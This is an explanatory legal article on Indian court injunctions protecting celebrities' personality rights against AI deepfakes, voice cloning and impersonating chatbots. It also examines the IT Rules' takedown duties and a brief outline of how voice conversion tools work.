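# Indian personality rights injunctions against AI deepfakes and voice cloning

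## The law behind the orders: personality rights, interim injunctions and platform liability

Indian courts use the term "personality rights" for a person's control over the use of their name, face, voice and other identifying traits. The publicity right is the commercial part of this, control over who profits from a person's identity. Since 2023, India's High Courts, chiefly those in Delhi and Bombay, have used both rights against deepfakes and voice cloning. Deepfakes are images, videos or recordings made or altered with AI so that a real person seems to do or say something they did not. Voice cloning uses AI trained on recordings of a person to produce new speech or singing in that person's voice. The plaintiffs are mostly film stars and singers. Judges have made most of the orders at the start of a suit, before hearing the people who posted or sold the material.

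A typical plaintiff asks the court to stop named websites, sellers and AI tool providers from using the star's identity, to bind unknown people to the same terms, and to make platforms take down a list of links and disclose who ran the accounts. No single Indian statute provides for this. *Borrowed Clothes* (Verma, 2026) describes film stars, cricketers and television personalities bringing the same complaint to the Delhi High Court in almost any week of 2026, under statutes that do not mention the right the plaintiffs assert.

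Several Indian statutes partly protect a person's identity. Under the Trade Marks Act 1999, an actor can register a name as a brand for particular goods. The Copyright Act 1957 protects films, songs and performances, but not a face. The Information Technology Act 2000 punishes cheating by impersonation through a computer, but enforcement is left to the police. Lawyers therefore plead several claims together. In one 2025 suit, the Delhi High Court recorded claims for misappropriation of personality and publicity rights, infringement of copyright and performer's rights, and passing off.

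### Privacy, passing off and the performer's right

The privacy strand begins with *R. Rajagopal v State of Tamil Nadu* (1994). A Tamil magazine wanted to publish the life story of Auto Shankar, a prisoner sentenced to death, over the objections of prison officials. The Supreme Court let the magazine print whatever appeared in public records and required consent for the rest. It also said that a publisher commits a civil wrong by using a person's name or likeness without consent for "advertising — or non-advertising — purposes". That remark was an aside in a dispute about a memoir, but later judges have relied on it heavily. The Delhi High Court quoted the passage at length in *Anil Kapoor versus Simply Life India & Ors* (2023), the first of the AI-era orders.

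In *Puttaswamy* (2017), nine judges of the Supreme Court held that privacy is a fundamental right under the Constitution. Justice Sanjay Kishan Kaul wrote in a separate opinion that individuals should be able to control the commercial use of their identity. The case gave personality rights a constitutional basis but no ready-made remedy against private parties. Constitutional privacy developed as a protection against the state, and a suit against a private party, such as a T-shirt seller, ordinarily rests on a civil wrong.

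Passing off, the common law wrong of misleading the public into thinking that goods or services come from, or are endorsed by, someone else, usually fills that gap. In *DM Entertainment v Baby Gift House* (2010), the company that held the singer Daler Mehndi's rights sued shops over dolls that looked like him and played lines from his songs. The Delhi High Court treated the dolls as falsely suggesting his endorsement and breaching his publicity right.

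The Delhi High Court went further in *Titan v Ramkumar* (2012), where a jeweller had copied an advertisement for which Titan, the owner of the Tanishq jewellery brand, had engaged the actor Amitabh Bachchan and his wife Jaya. The court held that the plaintiff must have an enforceable right in a person's identity, and that the public must be able to identify that person from the unauthorised use. If the celebrity was identifiable, the plaintiff did not need to prove confusion or deception. This is hard to reconcile with passing off, which is based on deception. If *Titan* is right, an honest disclaimer on an AI-made advertisement is no defence, though it might be a good one on a strict passing-off view.

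The remaining source is section 38B of the Copyright Act, added in 2012. It gives performers moral rights that they keep even after selling the economic rights in a performance. A performer can insist on credit, and can restrain or claim damages for a distortion or mutilation of the performance that would harm their reputation. The section easily covers a doctored film clip, but it is hard to apply to a cloned voice singing a song the singer never recorded, because the software has created a new performance without altering an existing one.

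The same courts had recognised limits on personality rights before deepfake cases reached them. In *DM Entertainment* the judge warned that too much emphasis on a famous person's publicity right could chill free speech, and that caricature, lampooning and parody may not infringe it. Both sides argued the point in *Digital Collectibles v Galactus* (2023). The plaintiff held exclusive licences from cricketers to sell digital player cards, and it sued a rival whose fantasy game used players' names and drawn likenesses on its own cards. The Delhi High Court refused an interim injunction. It held that anyone, even a business, could use information already in the public domain, and that free speech covered the use of celebrities' names and images in satire, art, scholarship and news.

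Galactus had appeared in court and argued its side, which few defendants in this field do. Five months after the decision, Kapoor's lawyers argued that it was limited to its facts: the parties were competing gaming platforms, a business would have closed without the players' images, the website carried a disclaimer, and the tokens did not use real photographs.

### Interim injunctions and unnamed defendants

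Indian civil suits can run for years, so the interim injunction, which holds until trial, is the order that matters in practice. Courts grant it under Order XXXIX of the Code of Civil Procedure, applying a three-part test. The plaintiff must show a prima facie case, meaning a claim that looks sound on the papers and deserves a trial. The balance of convenience must favour the plaintiff, so refusing the order must threaten more harm to the plaintiff than granting it would to the defendant. The plaintiff must also be likely to suffer irreparable harm without the order, meaning harm that money cannot later compensate for.

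A judge must normally notify the defendant before granting an injunction. Rule 3 of the Order allows an exception when the delay would defeat the injunction's purpose, provided that the judge records reasons and the plaintiff promptly sends the defendant the papers. Such an order is called an ex parte ad interim injunction, meaning a temporary order made at the start of a suit without hearing the defendant. The defendant can ask the court to vary or discharge it, and the Code requires the court to try to decide the injunction application within thirty days.

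Online, the plaintiff often does not know whom to sue. A court can solve this with a John Doe order, which applies to unidentified wrongdoers, whom Indian suits often name "Ashok Kumar". The Delhi High Court adopted such orders in 2002 against cable operators pirating football World Cup broadcasts. In a personality rights suit, the plaintiff attaches a list of links, asks platforms for the account holders' details, and adds those people as defendants once they are identified. The order can affect someone who learns of the suit only when a post disappears.

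Amitabh Bachchan's suit of November 2022 shows how the Delhi High Court applied the test before AI became central to these cases. According to AZB & Partners' *Delhi HC Passes Omnibus Order Upholding Actor Amitabh Bachchan's Personality Rights* (2022), he complained of lottery messages and of WhatsApp messages that used his name, image and voice to promote fake versions of *Kaun Banega Crorepati*, the television quiz he hosts. Nobody appeared for the defendants in *Amitabh Bachchan versus Rajat Nagi & Ors* (2022). Justice Navin Chawla relied on *Titan* for the publicity right and dealt with all three parts of the test in one paragraph. He found that Bachchan was plainly well known, that the defendants appeared to be using his celebrity to promote their own activities without permission, and that his reputation was likely to suffer.

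SCC Online's *Delhi High Court grants ex-parte ad-interim injunction to Amitabh Bachchan* reports that the order barred the defendants from using the names "Amitabh Bachchan", "Bachchan", "BigB" and "AB", his voice, his image or any other attribute exclusively identifiable with him for commercial or personal gain. The order also bound unknown defendants. JSA's *Delhi High Court recognises an individual's "Personality Rights"* (2022) described the decision as the first of its kind and as "effectively restraining the world at large". The judge also issued directions to government authorities and telecom companies. He gave Bachchan two days to send the defendants the papers and listed the case before a registrar on 20 March 2023, almost four months later.

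This brevity is easy to defend in the fake lottery cases, where victims were losing money and there is no obvious honest defence. It is harder to defend when the targeted material might be a joke or journalism. In *Bloomberg v Zee* (2024), a defamation dispute over a news article, the Supreme Court set aside an interim injunction because the trial judge had recited the three-part test without applying it to the facts. The Court added that judges should restrain publication before trial only in exceptional cases. Although personality rights suits differ from defamation suits, the material they target can be just as close to protected speech.

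### When a platform must take material down

An injunction against an anonymous uploader does little unless the host acts on it. Indian law calls the host an intermediary, meaning a service that carries other people's content, such as YouTube, Instagram or an online marketplace. Section 79 of the Information Technology Act gives intermediaries a safe harbour, which protects them from liability for what users post. To keep it, the service must not select or modify what it transmits, must exercise due diligence, and must not have aided the unlawful act. It must also remove unlawful material quickly once it has "actual knowledge" of it or the government notifies it. If a platform loses safe harbour, the plaintiff must still prove that the platform itself committed a wrong.

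A platform's liability then depends on what counts as actual knowledge. In *Shreya Singhal v Union of India* (2015), the Supreme Court held that it means knowledge of a court order telling the intermediary to remove the material, so a lawyer's letter is not enough. If it were, a platform would have to judge millions of private demands, and the safe course would be to delete whatever anyone complained about. Both court orders and government notices must also keep to the grounds on which Article 19(2) of the Constitution allows restrictions on speech. The need for a court order partly explains why celebrities sue, since an order can oblige a platform to act where a demand letter might not.

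The Ministry of Electronics and Information Technology (MeitY) makes the Information Technology (Intermediary Guidelines and Digital Media Ethics Code) Rules, 2021 (the IT Rules), which detail the due diligence an intermediary must show. Rule 3(1)(d) added a deadline to the holding in *Shreya Singhal*. An intermediary that receives a court order, or a government notice under section 79, must now remove the material within three hours, reduced from 36.

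Hindustan Times' *The government's two routes to getting social media posts taken down, explained* (2026) distinguishes two government powers, the section 79 notice and the blocking order under section 69A of the Act. A blocking order requires a listed ground, such as national security, public order or friendly relations with other states, and each order states its own deadline. A film star's reputation is not a listed ground, so section 69A is a poor fit for most celebrity deepfakes. It still matters in these suits because MeitY can use the blocking procedure to carry out a court's order to block a site, so plaintiffs often ask judges to direct the ministry to do so.

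Section 79 notices have drawn more criticism. In October 2025, MeitY amended rule 3(1)(d), with effect from 15 November, to require a reasoned notice from a senior officer that identifies the material and the legal basis for removing it. The government's Digital India site presents the change as a safeguard for transparent and proportionate removal. Human Rights Watch's *India proposed rules to expand online censorship* (2026) criticises the amendment for formalising Sahyog, a Home Ministry portal through which many agencies and state governments can send notices. It quotes the Internet Freedom Foundation, a digital rights group, which objects that this channel lacks "hearings, independent committee review, or public disclosure". Both descriptions can be accurate, because a notice may give reasons without reaching the person whose post it removes.

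Victims can also complain directly to the platform, without going through a judge or an official. Rule 3(2)(b) applies when an individual, or someone acting for them, reports content that shows them nude or in a sexual act, or that impersonates them electronically, "including artificially morphed images". The platform must then take all reasonable and practicable measures to remove the content within two hours of the complaint, reduced from the original 24. *Shreya Singhal* declined to require platforms to remove content on a private complaint alone, but this rule does require them to act on one in cases of impersonation. The process is free and open to people who are not famous, but it produces no finding against the uploader and no order that the victim can use against the next copy.

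The limits, as first written and as they have stood since 20 February 2026, are as follows.

| What the platform receives | Rule | First limit | Present limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Court order or section 79 government notice | 3(1)(d) | 36 hours (2021) | 3 hours |
| Complaint of nudity, sexual content, impersonation or morphed images | 3(2)(b) | 24 hours (2021) | 2 hours |
| Most other requests to remove content that the rules prohibit | 3(2)(a), proviso | 72 hours (2022) | 36 hours |
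| Any other user grievance | 3(2)(a) | 15 days (2021) | 7 days |

### The 2026 rules on synthetic content

MeitY's *Information Technology (Intermediary Guidelines and Digital Media Ethics Code) Amendment Rules, 2026* introduced the shorter limits. The ministry notified the rules on 10 February 2026, and they took effect ten days later. They also brought AI-made media explicitly under the IT Rules as "synthetically generated information". The term covers audio or visual material created or altered with a computer so that it appears real and depicts a person or event in a way viewers are likely to find "indistinguishable from a natural person or real-world event". The definition excludes routine editing that does not distort the original's meaning, good-faith documents and teaching materials that create no false record, and changes made solely for translation or accessibility.

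An intermediary whose service can create or spread such material has two main duties. First, it must use reasonable technical measures, including automated tools, to stop users from making or sharing unlawful synthetic content, which expressly includes content that misrepresents a person's identity, voice, conduct or statements in a way likely to deceive. Second, it must ensure that all other synthetic content carries a prominent label, or a spoken disclosure at the start if it is audio. As far as technically feasible, this content must also carry permanent metadata identifying the tool used to make it, and the intermediary may not let users remove these markers. MeitY's earlier draft required the label to cover at least a tenth of the image, or the first tenth of a recording, but the final text sets no size.

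Before a post is published, the largest social media platforms must also ask the user whether it is synthetic, use technical means to check the answer, and label the post if it is. A platform fails in its due diligence if it knowingly permits or promotes synthetic content in breach of the rules, or fails to act on it. The amendments confirm that removing material in compliance with the rules, even with automated tools, does not breach the section 79 conditions on selecting or modifying content. A platform with two or three hours to decide therefore has good reason to remove first.

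These rules and personality rights overlap only in part. An obvious cartoon of an actor is not synthetically generated information, because nobody would mistake it for him, but a seller who prints it on mugs may infringe his publicity right. A clearly labelled voice clone may satisfy the rules and still give the singer grounds to sue. Consent decides most personality rights claims but is not part of the definition of synthetically generated information. An advertisement that uses a realistic AI double of an actor therefore needs a label even if he licensed the double and has no complaint.

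The February text appears to be the latest change to the rules themselves as of early December 2026. MeitY's *Corrigenda* (2026), published on 26 February, corrected references to criminal statutes and changed no deadlines. IANS's *Govt strengthens framework to curb AI‑generated deepfakes; mandates faster takedown* (2026) reported an official statement in August that announced faster removal, but the statement seems to have restated the February limits. A larger change is pending. MeitY's *Inviting feedback/comments of stakeholders on the Draft amendments* (2026), published on 30 March, proposed a rule on compliance with the ministry's advisories and directions. ThePrint's *Comply or lose safe harbour* explains that platforms could previously contest advisories or delay acting on them without consequence, whereas the draft would make safe harbour depend on obeying them. The rule was not yet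 in force on 22 August, when Hindustan Times' *MeitY set to notify portion of IT Rules for stricter compliances* (2026) reported that the ministry might bring it into force separately from the rest of the draft.

Courts have also begun to consider the users whose content is removed. In October, the Punjab and Haryana High Court held that authorities who order a takedown must also inform the user, reading this duty into the IT Rules from the principles of natural justice, according to Bar & Bench's *Social media users must be given copy of takedown order*. A MeitY advisory then asked platforms to share government takedown notices, but not section 69A blocking orders, with the people affected, Hindustan Times' *Tell users about takedown notices* (2026) reported on 2 December. LiveLaw (2026), a legal news service, has challenged the automated blocking that the February rules call for. It petitioned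 the Delhi High Court after Instagram restricted two of its reels about Supreme Court proceedings, and the court issued notice on 19 November.

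## 2023 and 2024: the first orders against deepfakes and cloned voices

When the actor Anil Kapoor sued in September 2023, the IT Rules did not yet expressly cover AI-made media, and the closest precedent was the order Amitabh Bachchan had obtained ten months earlier. Kapoor has appeared in more than 100 films and is known for the way he delivers "jhakaas", Marathi slang for "fantastic". Most of his complaint concerned ordinary merchandise and fraud. One defendant, Simply Life India, collected fees by falsely promising that he would appear as a motivational speaker. Others sold T-shirts, key chains, face masks, ringtones and forged autographs, and people unconnected with him had registered three domain names based on his name.

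The AI claims mainly concerned two defendants. Refaceshorts, a channel, posted deepfakes showing Kapoor as the actress Katrina Kaif, and Shahid SK used generative AI to turn Kapoor into Disney characters. The Delhi High Court also recorded complaints about face swaps with two other actresses, Madhuri Dixit and the late Sridevi, and about fake pornographic videos.

### Anil Kapoor: a ban on misusing AI tools

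Justice Prathiba Singh's reasons concerned both money and dignity. She held that endorsements are a major part of a celebrity's livelihood and that unlicensed merchandise reduces that income. The morphed videos demeaned both Kapoor and the actresses, who were not parties to the suit. She treated dilution and tarnishment as wrongs he could sue over. Both come from trade mark law, where dilution means weakening a mark's distinctiveness and tarnishment means damaging its reputation. She also wanted to protect his family and friends, who would not like to see his image misused, which is an odd ground for a right that belongs to the person depicted.

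She accepted that the right to free speech protects news, satire, "parody that is authentic" and genuine criticism of well-known people. In her view, speech becomes illegal once it tarnishes or jeopardises the individual's personality. She did not explain what makes a parody authentic. Good satire usually damages its target's reputation, so tarnishment alone cannot separate lawful jokes from unlawful ones. The omission matters a good deal for a cartoon that nobody would mistake for a photograph, though hardly at all for a fake booking agency.

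The injunction barred the first sixteen defendants from using Kapoor's name, likeness, image, voice or other aspects of his persona to make merchandise or ringtones. It also barred them from misusing those attributes through AI, machine learning, deepfakes, face morphing or GIFs. It is unclear whether the ban covers a free fan-made deepfake, because the order applies to misuse "either for monetary gains or otherwise" but then refers to videos and photographs made "for commercial purposes". The ban applied to people who used such tools, and the question of whether supplying one could be unlawful did not arise.

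Kapoor's lawyers also attached 44 links. Nineteen led to shops and fifteen to YouTube Shorts. The rest included two pornographic sites, a page of AI pictures showing Bollywood actors as oversized people, and a blog post from 2014. The judge gave no separate reasons for any of the links. Since YouTube, Amazon and eBay were not defendants, she told internet service providers to take the links down immediately, although a provider can only block access to a YouTube video, not delete it. She also directed MeitY and the Department of Telecommunications to issue blocking orders for the same links and for any others carrying pornographic videos of Kapoor. The domain registrars had to lock the three domain names, tell Kapoor within a week who had registered them, and transfer them to him for the usual charges.

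Seven months later, Justice Sanjeev Narula ruled on the suit in the Delhi High Court's *Anil Kapoor versus Simply Life India & Ors* (2024). Ten defendants, including the deepfake channel Refaceshorts, had received the papers but filed no defence within the 120-day limit. Narula granted a decree, the court's final order, with a permanent injunction against all ten. Kapoor gave up his claims for damages and costs. Because Refaceshorts lost by default, nobody argued over what makes a deepfake unlawful. Simply Life and a defendant accused of selling morphed images had settled.

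Shahid SK, the defendant with the cartoons, had not appeared or filed a defence either, but the decree did not cover him. Kapoor's lawyer said that the court needed to consider the use of AI to create fake images, and Narula postponed argument on Shahid SK's use of AI to the next hearing.

Hearing from the defendants also exposed two problems with the 2023 order. A clothing showroom that had been under injunction since then for advertising suits with Kapoor's picture told the court that it had never uploaded the advertisement. The listing gave the showroom's address but a different business name. Narula also withdrew the direction to transfer the domain names, calling it "an inadvertent error", because the people who had registered them should first have a chance to answer Kapoor's claim. The names stayed locked in the meantime.

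### Jackie Shroff: a chatbot and a "Thug Life" video

Two weeks after that hearing, the same judge dealt with a suit by another veteran actor, Jackie Shroff. The defendants in *Jaikishan Kakubhai Saraf Alias Jackie Shroff vs The Peppy Store & Ors* (Narula, 2024) included poster and T-shirt sellers, GIF libraries, video makers, a restaurant using his catchword "Bhidu" (Marathi slang for a close friend), and a company hosting a chatbot that imitated him. His lawyers asked for an immediate injunction against only some of them. They did not press the claim against the restaurant, and they postponed the claim against a defendant accused of using generative AI to make content about Shroff.

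In two sentences of reasoning, Narula found that the chatbot, which answered users as Shroff would, prima facie violated the actor's personality rights. He barred the company, Reclation Technologies, from commercially using an unlicensed AI chatbot with attributes of Shroff's persona. He did not discuss whether users believed they were talking to the actor, or whether a label would have helped. His reasoning on merchandise was more traditional. He said that posters and autographed pictures suggest to the public that the star endorses them.

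One merchandise seller, The Peppy Store, contested the claim. It sold wall art with animated images of Shroff and other actors. Its lawyer called the work fair use, warned of a chilling effect on artists whose work draws on public figures, and cited a 2018 Instagram video in which Shroff appeared to meet and encourage the artist. Shroff's lawyer disputed the video's authenticity and relevance. Narula did not resolve the dispute, but held the shop to its statement that it had already removed the listing.

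Narula looked much more closely at a video by the YouTuber Mahesh Keshwala, which had 1.3 million views. It combined clips of Shroff's interviews, pausing after his retorts to add sunglasses, a gold chain and the caption "Thug Life". Shroff's lawyer called this derogatory. After watching the video and looking up the phrase, Narula thought it could be a tribute, since the meme usually celebrates boldness and the video introduced no falsehoods. He added that such videos provide a livelihood for many young people, and that blocking them could deter others from speaking. He declined to grant an injunction before Keshwala had a chance to respond.

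Narula restrained two other video makers without giving them such a hearing. One had distorted Shroff's face so that he seemed to sing a song containing profanity, and the other had laid abusive audio over a clip of him. The order barred both from distorting videos of Shroff for commercial purposes in ways that tarnished his reputation. Keshwala's case can be distinguished, because he embellished what Shroff had really said, while the others made Shroff appear to say something else. But crude dubbing is also an old form of comedy, and the two had no chance to argue this before the judge ruled.

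The annexed list was much shorter than Kapoor's, with eight links to pornographic sites and two to shop listings. Narula directed the telecom department and MeitY to have internet providers block the links.

### How the tools turn one voice into another

Arijit Singh's suit in Bombay extended to the companies that supply AI tools. Singh is a playback singer, who records songs for film actors to mime on screen. His complaint described a method called "Real Voice Cloning", or RVC. Parmar (2025), in *AI voice cloning*, identifies it as retrieval-based voice conversion, an open-source program for cloning a voice from existing audio.

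Conversion begins with a recording, often of the user singing. *Real-Time and Accurate* (2024), a paper on one such system, defines the task as replacing the source singer's voice with the target singer's while keeping the content and melody. The software therefore has to separate qualities that are mixed in a single sound wave. A neural network called a content encoder extracts the words but not the singer's identity. A second component tracks the pitch note by note, and a third captures timbre, the quality that lets a listener tell two singers apart on the same note. A generator then combines all three into a new recording. In the *SaMoye* (2024) system, the words and pitch come from the user's audio, and only the timbre comes from a reference recording of the target singer.

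The separation is imperfect, and traces of the user's own voice can survive in the output. In a comparison of voice tools, *AutoVisual Fusion Suite* (2024) explains that RVC reduces this "tone leakage" by replacing each piece of the user's audio with the closest match in the data extracted from the target's recordings. The "retrieval" in RVC's name refers to the search for that match. The project's documentation on Hugging Face, a site for sharing AI models, advertises quick training even on weak graphics cards. The developers have trained a base model on nearly 50 hours of open-source recordings, so a hobbyist only needs to add recordings of the chosen singer.

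According to Singh, one platform held a dataset of 456 of his songs, uploaded without permission, that let anyone convert text, speech or a song into his voice. On another site, Jammable, a user could paste a YouTube link or upload a file and get it back in the voice of a model carrying Singh's name and photograph. Parmar writes that such tools can clone a voice from a few seconds of audio with up to 95 percent accuracy, but does not say what the percentage measures.

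### Arijit Singh: liability for offering the tool

In the Bombay High Court's *Arijit Singh Versus Codible Ventures LLP and Ors* (2024), Justice R.I. Chagla decided Singh's application on 26 July 2024 without notifying the 38 defendants. Eight were AI platforms, their operators or people promoting them. The others included merchandise sellers, two GIF libraries, a Bengaluru pub that had advertised an event with Singh's name and picture, the organiser of a virtual-reality concert, domain registrars, online marketplaces and Google.

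Chagla required three things: that the plaintiff is a celebrity, that the public can identify him from the unauthorised use, and that the use is for commercial gain. He found all three on a first look at the papers. He then went further than either Delhi judge had, holding that making available AI tools that convert any voice into a celebrity's without permission "constitutes a violation of the celebrity's personality rights". He reasoned that the voice is a key part of a performer's identity, and that such tools leave the performer unable to prevent commercial and deceptive uses of it. The platforms were also using Singh's popularity to draw visitors and "emboldening" them to make counterfeit recordings.

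That passage contains two grounds of liability. On the narrower one, a company that advertises an "Arijit Singh" voice model is liable for its own conduct, because it uses his name and photograph to attract customers, much as a T-shirt seller does. On the wider one, the company is liable because of what its users can do. The evidence easily supported the narrower ground, since several of the websites had pages devoted to Singh's voice. The wider ground could also cover a general-purpose converter that never mentions Singh but lets users load his songs. Chagla did not say whether it does, and he did not consider whether any of the platforms could claim safe harbour. In 2025 the Bombay High Court relied on his order to protect the singer Asha Bhosle.

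The injunction barred the defendants from exploiting Singh's name, voice, "vocal style and technique", manner of singing, image, signature and other attributes without consent. It expressly covered AI voice models, voice conversion tools, synthesised voices and digital avatars. Singh had told the court that he had for years chosen not to endorse brands, so the injunction protected that choice as well as his income.

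Chagla's directions were more cautious than the language of his reasoning. Singh's lawyers asked for the removal of all infringing content the defendants had uploaded, as well as a list of links, but Chagla struck out the broader request and ordered only the listed links taken down. Five YouTube videos, some of them tutorials on cloning Singh's voice, could stay up if their makers edited out every reference to Singh and his voice. Chagla agreed with Singh's lawyer that free speech allows critique and commentary but does not permit exploiting a persona for profit. He ordered registrars to lock arijitsingh.com and arijitsingh.in, but postponed deciding whether to transfer the domains until he had heard from the registrars. He also gave marketplaces and registrars two weeks to disclose who was behind specified shops and websites, including the registrant of huggingface.co.

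The order Singh obtained was to last until 3 September 2024, and the defendants could ask the court to change it on seven working days' notice. Parmar therefore overstates the result when he writes that Singh "sued and won a landmark case".

### What copyright could not reach, and who owns a style

Singh also pleaded his moral rights as a performer under section 38B of the Copyright Act, but SpicyIP's *[PART I] Synthetic Singers and Voice Theft* points out that the court did not address them. The injunction therefore rests on personality and publicity rights alone. This matters because copyright fits these facts badly. The lawyer Ameet Datta, whose criticisms appear in SpicyIP's *[PART II] Synthetic Singers and Voice Theft* (2024), asks how Singh could sue over the 456 songs when a performer does not hold the copyright in the recordings. The copyright owner, often a record label, could complain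 about the copying. But neither the owner nor Singh could use that copyright against a new track that only sounds like him, because the track need not reproduce any part of an existing recording.

| Conduct | Copyright in the recordings | Personality rights after the Singh order |
|---|---|---|
| Copying 456 songs to train a voice model | The owner of the recordings may sue | Not decided separately from the tool |
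| Selling a new song in Singh's cloned voice | No claim if the track reproduces no recording | Singh may sue |
| Offering a voice model under Singh's name | No claim over the name or the voice | Singh may sue |
| Offering a general voice converter | No claim without a copied recording | The broad wording may reach it, but the point is untested |

Parmar treats unauthorised training as both infringing the artist's copyright and taking his voice. The point about voice matches Chagla's reasoning, but he did not decide the copyright question, and for most film songs the artist would be the wrong person to bring that claim. Datta also thought the order paid too little attention to possible defences, the role of users who choose the voice, and Singh's reasons for suing so many unrelated defendants together.

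Chagla's test for personality rights first requires the plaintiff to be a celebrity, so it offers little protection to an unknown voice actor. SpicyIP contrasts this with a 2024 Beijing Internet Court decision that a software company had infringed an individual's personality rights by replicating their voice with AI.

The reference to "vocal style" is also a problem because singers learn phrasing and ornament from one another. If one of them could own a manner of singing, later singers could be sued for learning it. SpicyIP uses a hypothetical dispute between Amitabh Bachchan and Sudesh Bhosale, a singer who mimics him, to question how a court would decide whose persona an AI voice had taken. It also expresses concern about YouTubers who remix popular songs in other singers' voices, and questions why a court should treat software differently from a mimicry artist.

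The best reply is that resemblance alone is not enough under Chagla's test. The public must be able to identify Singh, and the imitator must be using him for commercial gain. A young singer who has absorbed his phrasing and releases songs under her own name is not trading on his identity. Human imitators can still infringe, however. In *Midler v Ford*, an American case that Kapoor's lawyers had cited in Delhi, Ford hired a voice double after Bette Midler turned down a car commercial, and Midler won. On this view, the same standard applies to people and machines, and it depends on whether the imitator is selling someone else's identity.

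This justifies stopping the cloning sites, but not the injunction's wording. The injunction extends to commercial or personal gain "and/or otherwise", which removes the limit that makes the reply persuasive. Parmar lists vocal style and technique among the traits the court found protectable, but in the order that list is Singh's own claim. The judge's finding covers his voice, photograph, likeness and "other attributes" without mentioning style, and the phrase in the injunction came from the relief his lawyers had drafted. Stopping the tools did not require protecting style either. Voice conversion takes its timbre from Singh and much of its phrasing from the user, so a ban on cloning his voice would have stopped it. Text-to-speech tools also have to generate the delivery, which is a somewhat better reason to protect a singer's manner, but Chagla did not draw that distinction.

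### The power behind the directions

None of the three orders cites the IT Rules. The judges acted under Order XXXIX of the Code of Civil Procedure, and Shroff's application also invoked section 151, which preserves a civil court's inherent powers. The courts used their own powers to impose the bans on sellers and AI companies, order domain locks and require disclosure of website owners. They also used them to instruct MeitY and the telecom department, which Shroff had joined to his suit only to help carry out the order. Kapoor's decree of April 2024, a final judgment, was not based on the rules either.

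Once an order reached a platform, the 36-hour limit then in force under the IT Rules applied, whatever timetable the judge had set. A platform that was a party to the suit, as Google and the marketplaces were in Singh's case, also risked punishment for disobeying the injunction. YouTube's position in Kapoor's case was less clear because the judge had addressed the takedown direction to internet providers, whereas *Shreya Singhal* requires it to be addressed to the platform itself.

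## 2025: takedown orders become routine

In September 2025, three Bollywood figures obtained interim injunctions from the Delhi High Court within nine days: the actress Aishwarya Rai Bachchan on the 9th, her husband, the actor Abhishek Bachchan, on the 10th, and the director Karan Johar on the 17th. By late November, the spiritual leader Sri Sri Ravi Shankar, the Telugu actor Nagarjuna and the journalist Sudhir Chaudhary had gone to the same court, according to *Delhi High Court Protects Ajay Devgn's Personality Rights* (2025). The judges could now cite Kapoor's and Shroff's orders for the right itself, and they focused mostly on who had to remove which links and how fast.

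### One link in Aishwarya Rai Bachchan's order

The defendants in the Delhi High Court's *Aishwarya Rai Bachchan v. Aishwaryaworld.com & Ors* (2025) included a website that passed itself off as Rai Bachchan's official site and an organisation that had sent her a letter calling her its chairman, with her picture on the letterhead. The case also covered a chatbot that made sexual remarks in her name, two YouTube channels that posted AI-generated videos of her in invented scenes with other celebrities, and several shops that sold T-shirts and mugs.

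Her lawyers listed the URLs of those YouTube videos in a schedule called Document B. Document A listed products on an online marketplace, and Document C listed URLs for the government to block. Google, which owns YouTube, had a lawyer in court on 9 September, but the channels did not. Her lawyers had given Google's address as the channels' address. Google's lawyer pointed out the mistake and promised to supply the channels' contact details within seven days.

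Justice Tejas Karia found a prima facie case against the sellers, the channels and the chatbot together, without giving separate reasons for any link. He wrote that all of them were misusing her persona through technology, including AI. Her lawyers had made that claim against the chatbot and the channels, but they had not accused the T-shirt shops of using AI.

Google had 72 hours from "receiving the Notice" to take the video down, twice the 36 hours that the IT Rules then allowed after a court order. The court issues this notice, and Google's lawyer accepted it at the hearing, so the time arguably began to run that day. Within seven days of the notice, Google also had to give the court the names, email addresses, phone numbers and registration details of the people behind the link, along with IP logs, which record the internet addresses an account has used. It had to file these in a sealed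 cover or a password-protected file. SCC Online's *Delhi HC grants interim injunction protecting Aishwarya Rai's Personality Rights* gives Google's takedown deadline as seven days, but Karia set that limit for the account details.

Once her lawyers had added the channel's owner to the suit and served him, he would have 30 days to file a defence. His video would be gone by then. Karia had listed the next hearing for 15 January 2026, four months away.

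For the sites in Document C, Karia gave MeitY and the Department of Telecommunications seven days to issue blocking directions. He told them to block specific web addresses, which they may not have been able to do. In November the government's lawyer told the same court, the Delhi High Court, in *Ajay Alias Vishal Veeru Devgan vs The Artists Planet & Ors* (2025) that the two departments could block only whole domain names. If she was right, they could block an offending page on an otherwise lawful site only by blocking the whole site.

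Karia made no provision for copies found later. Anyone who uploaded the video again would probably breach the injunction, since it also bound unknown defendants. But Karia did not restrain Google, whose duty covered only the listed links, so Bachchan would have to complain to YouTube or go back to court about a new copy. Reuters reported in *Spooked by AI, Bollywood stars drag Google into fight for 'personality rights'*, published by Arab News, that Karia had ordered 518 links and posts removed for the couple, and that similar videos were still on YouTube. One shows Abhishek posing and then, through AI manipulation, suddenly kissing a film actress.

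### Abhishek Bachchan's forged autographs and Karan Johar's memes

The Delhi High Court order for Abhishek Bachchan followed his wife's closely. Most of his named defendants sold merchandise, including posters with signatures he said were not authorised, and five YouTube channels used AI to show him with other celebrities or in sexual situations. Karia barred the defendants from using Abhishek's voice and performances, which his wife's order had not listed. He also protected the initials "AB" as part of Abhishek's name, although the court's 2022 order for his father, Amitabh, had already covered them.

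Karia changed the 72-hour period to start when a defendant received the order and the list of links, which removed the doubt about when "the Notice" arrived. A second change let Bachchan send both documents to the companies hosting certain other listed sites. These companies also had 72 hours to comply, even if they were not parties to the suit.

A different judge, Justice Manmeet Pritam Singh Arora, heard Johar's suit, much of which concerned jokes. His lawyers said that he had long ignored insulting memes but that they had become obscene. At the first hearing, on 15 September, Meta's lawyer objected that Johar was dragging ordinary people to court "for making an ordinary joke", as Bar and Bench reported. Arora agreed that she could not order every fan page removed. Storyboard18's *Karan Johar approaches Delhi HC to protect his personality rights* (2025) quotes her as saying that "memes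 are not necessarily disparaging" and that Johar should take later violations to the platforms before returning to court. The Delhi High Court order of that day records that she found his list of social media links ambiguous. She told his lawyers to sort the links by ground of complaint, such as disparagement or obscenity.

They came back two days later, and Arora granted the injunction in *Karan Johar v. Ashok Kumar/John Doe & Ors* (Delhi High Court, 2025). Google and Meta took no position on the merits, but their lawyers reminded her of the passage in *DM Entertainment* about caricature and parody. She left up eight links that looked like parody, six of them on Meta's services, until the next hearing. She also postponed deciding whether Johar could claim "toodles", his way of saying goodbye, as part of his persona.

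The judge ordered the remaining social media links removed within a week, on the ground that their profanity and innuendo tarnished Johar's reputation and "brand value". *DM Entertainment* is weak support for that order, because the passage she quoted goes on to say that a celebrity who feels disparaged by a caricature can seek damages for libel. She did not explain why Johar should get removal under personality rights instead. She also ordered the listed accounts in his name taken down because the public might mistake them for official ones.

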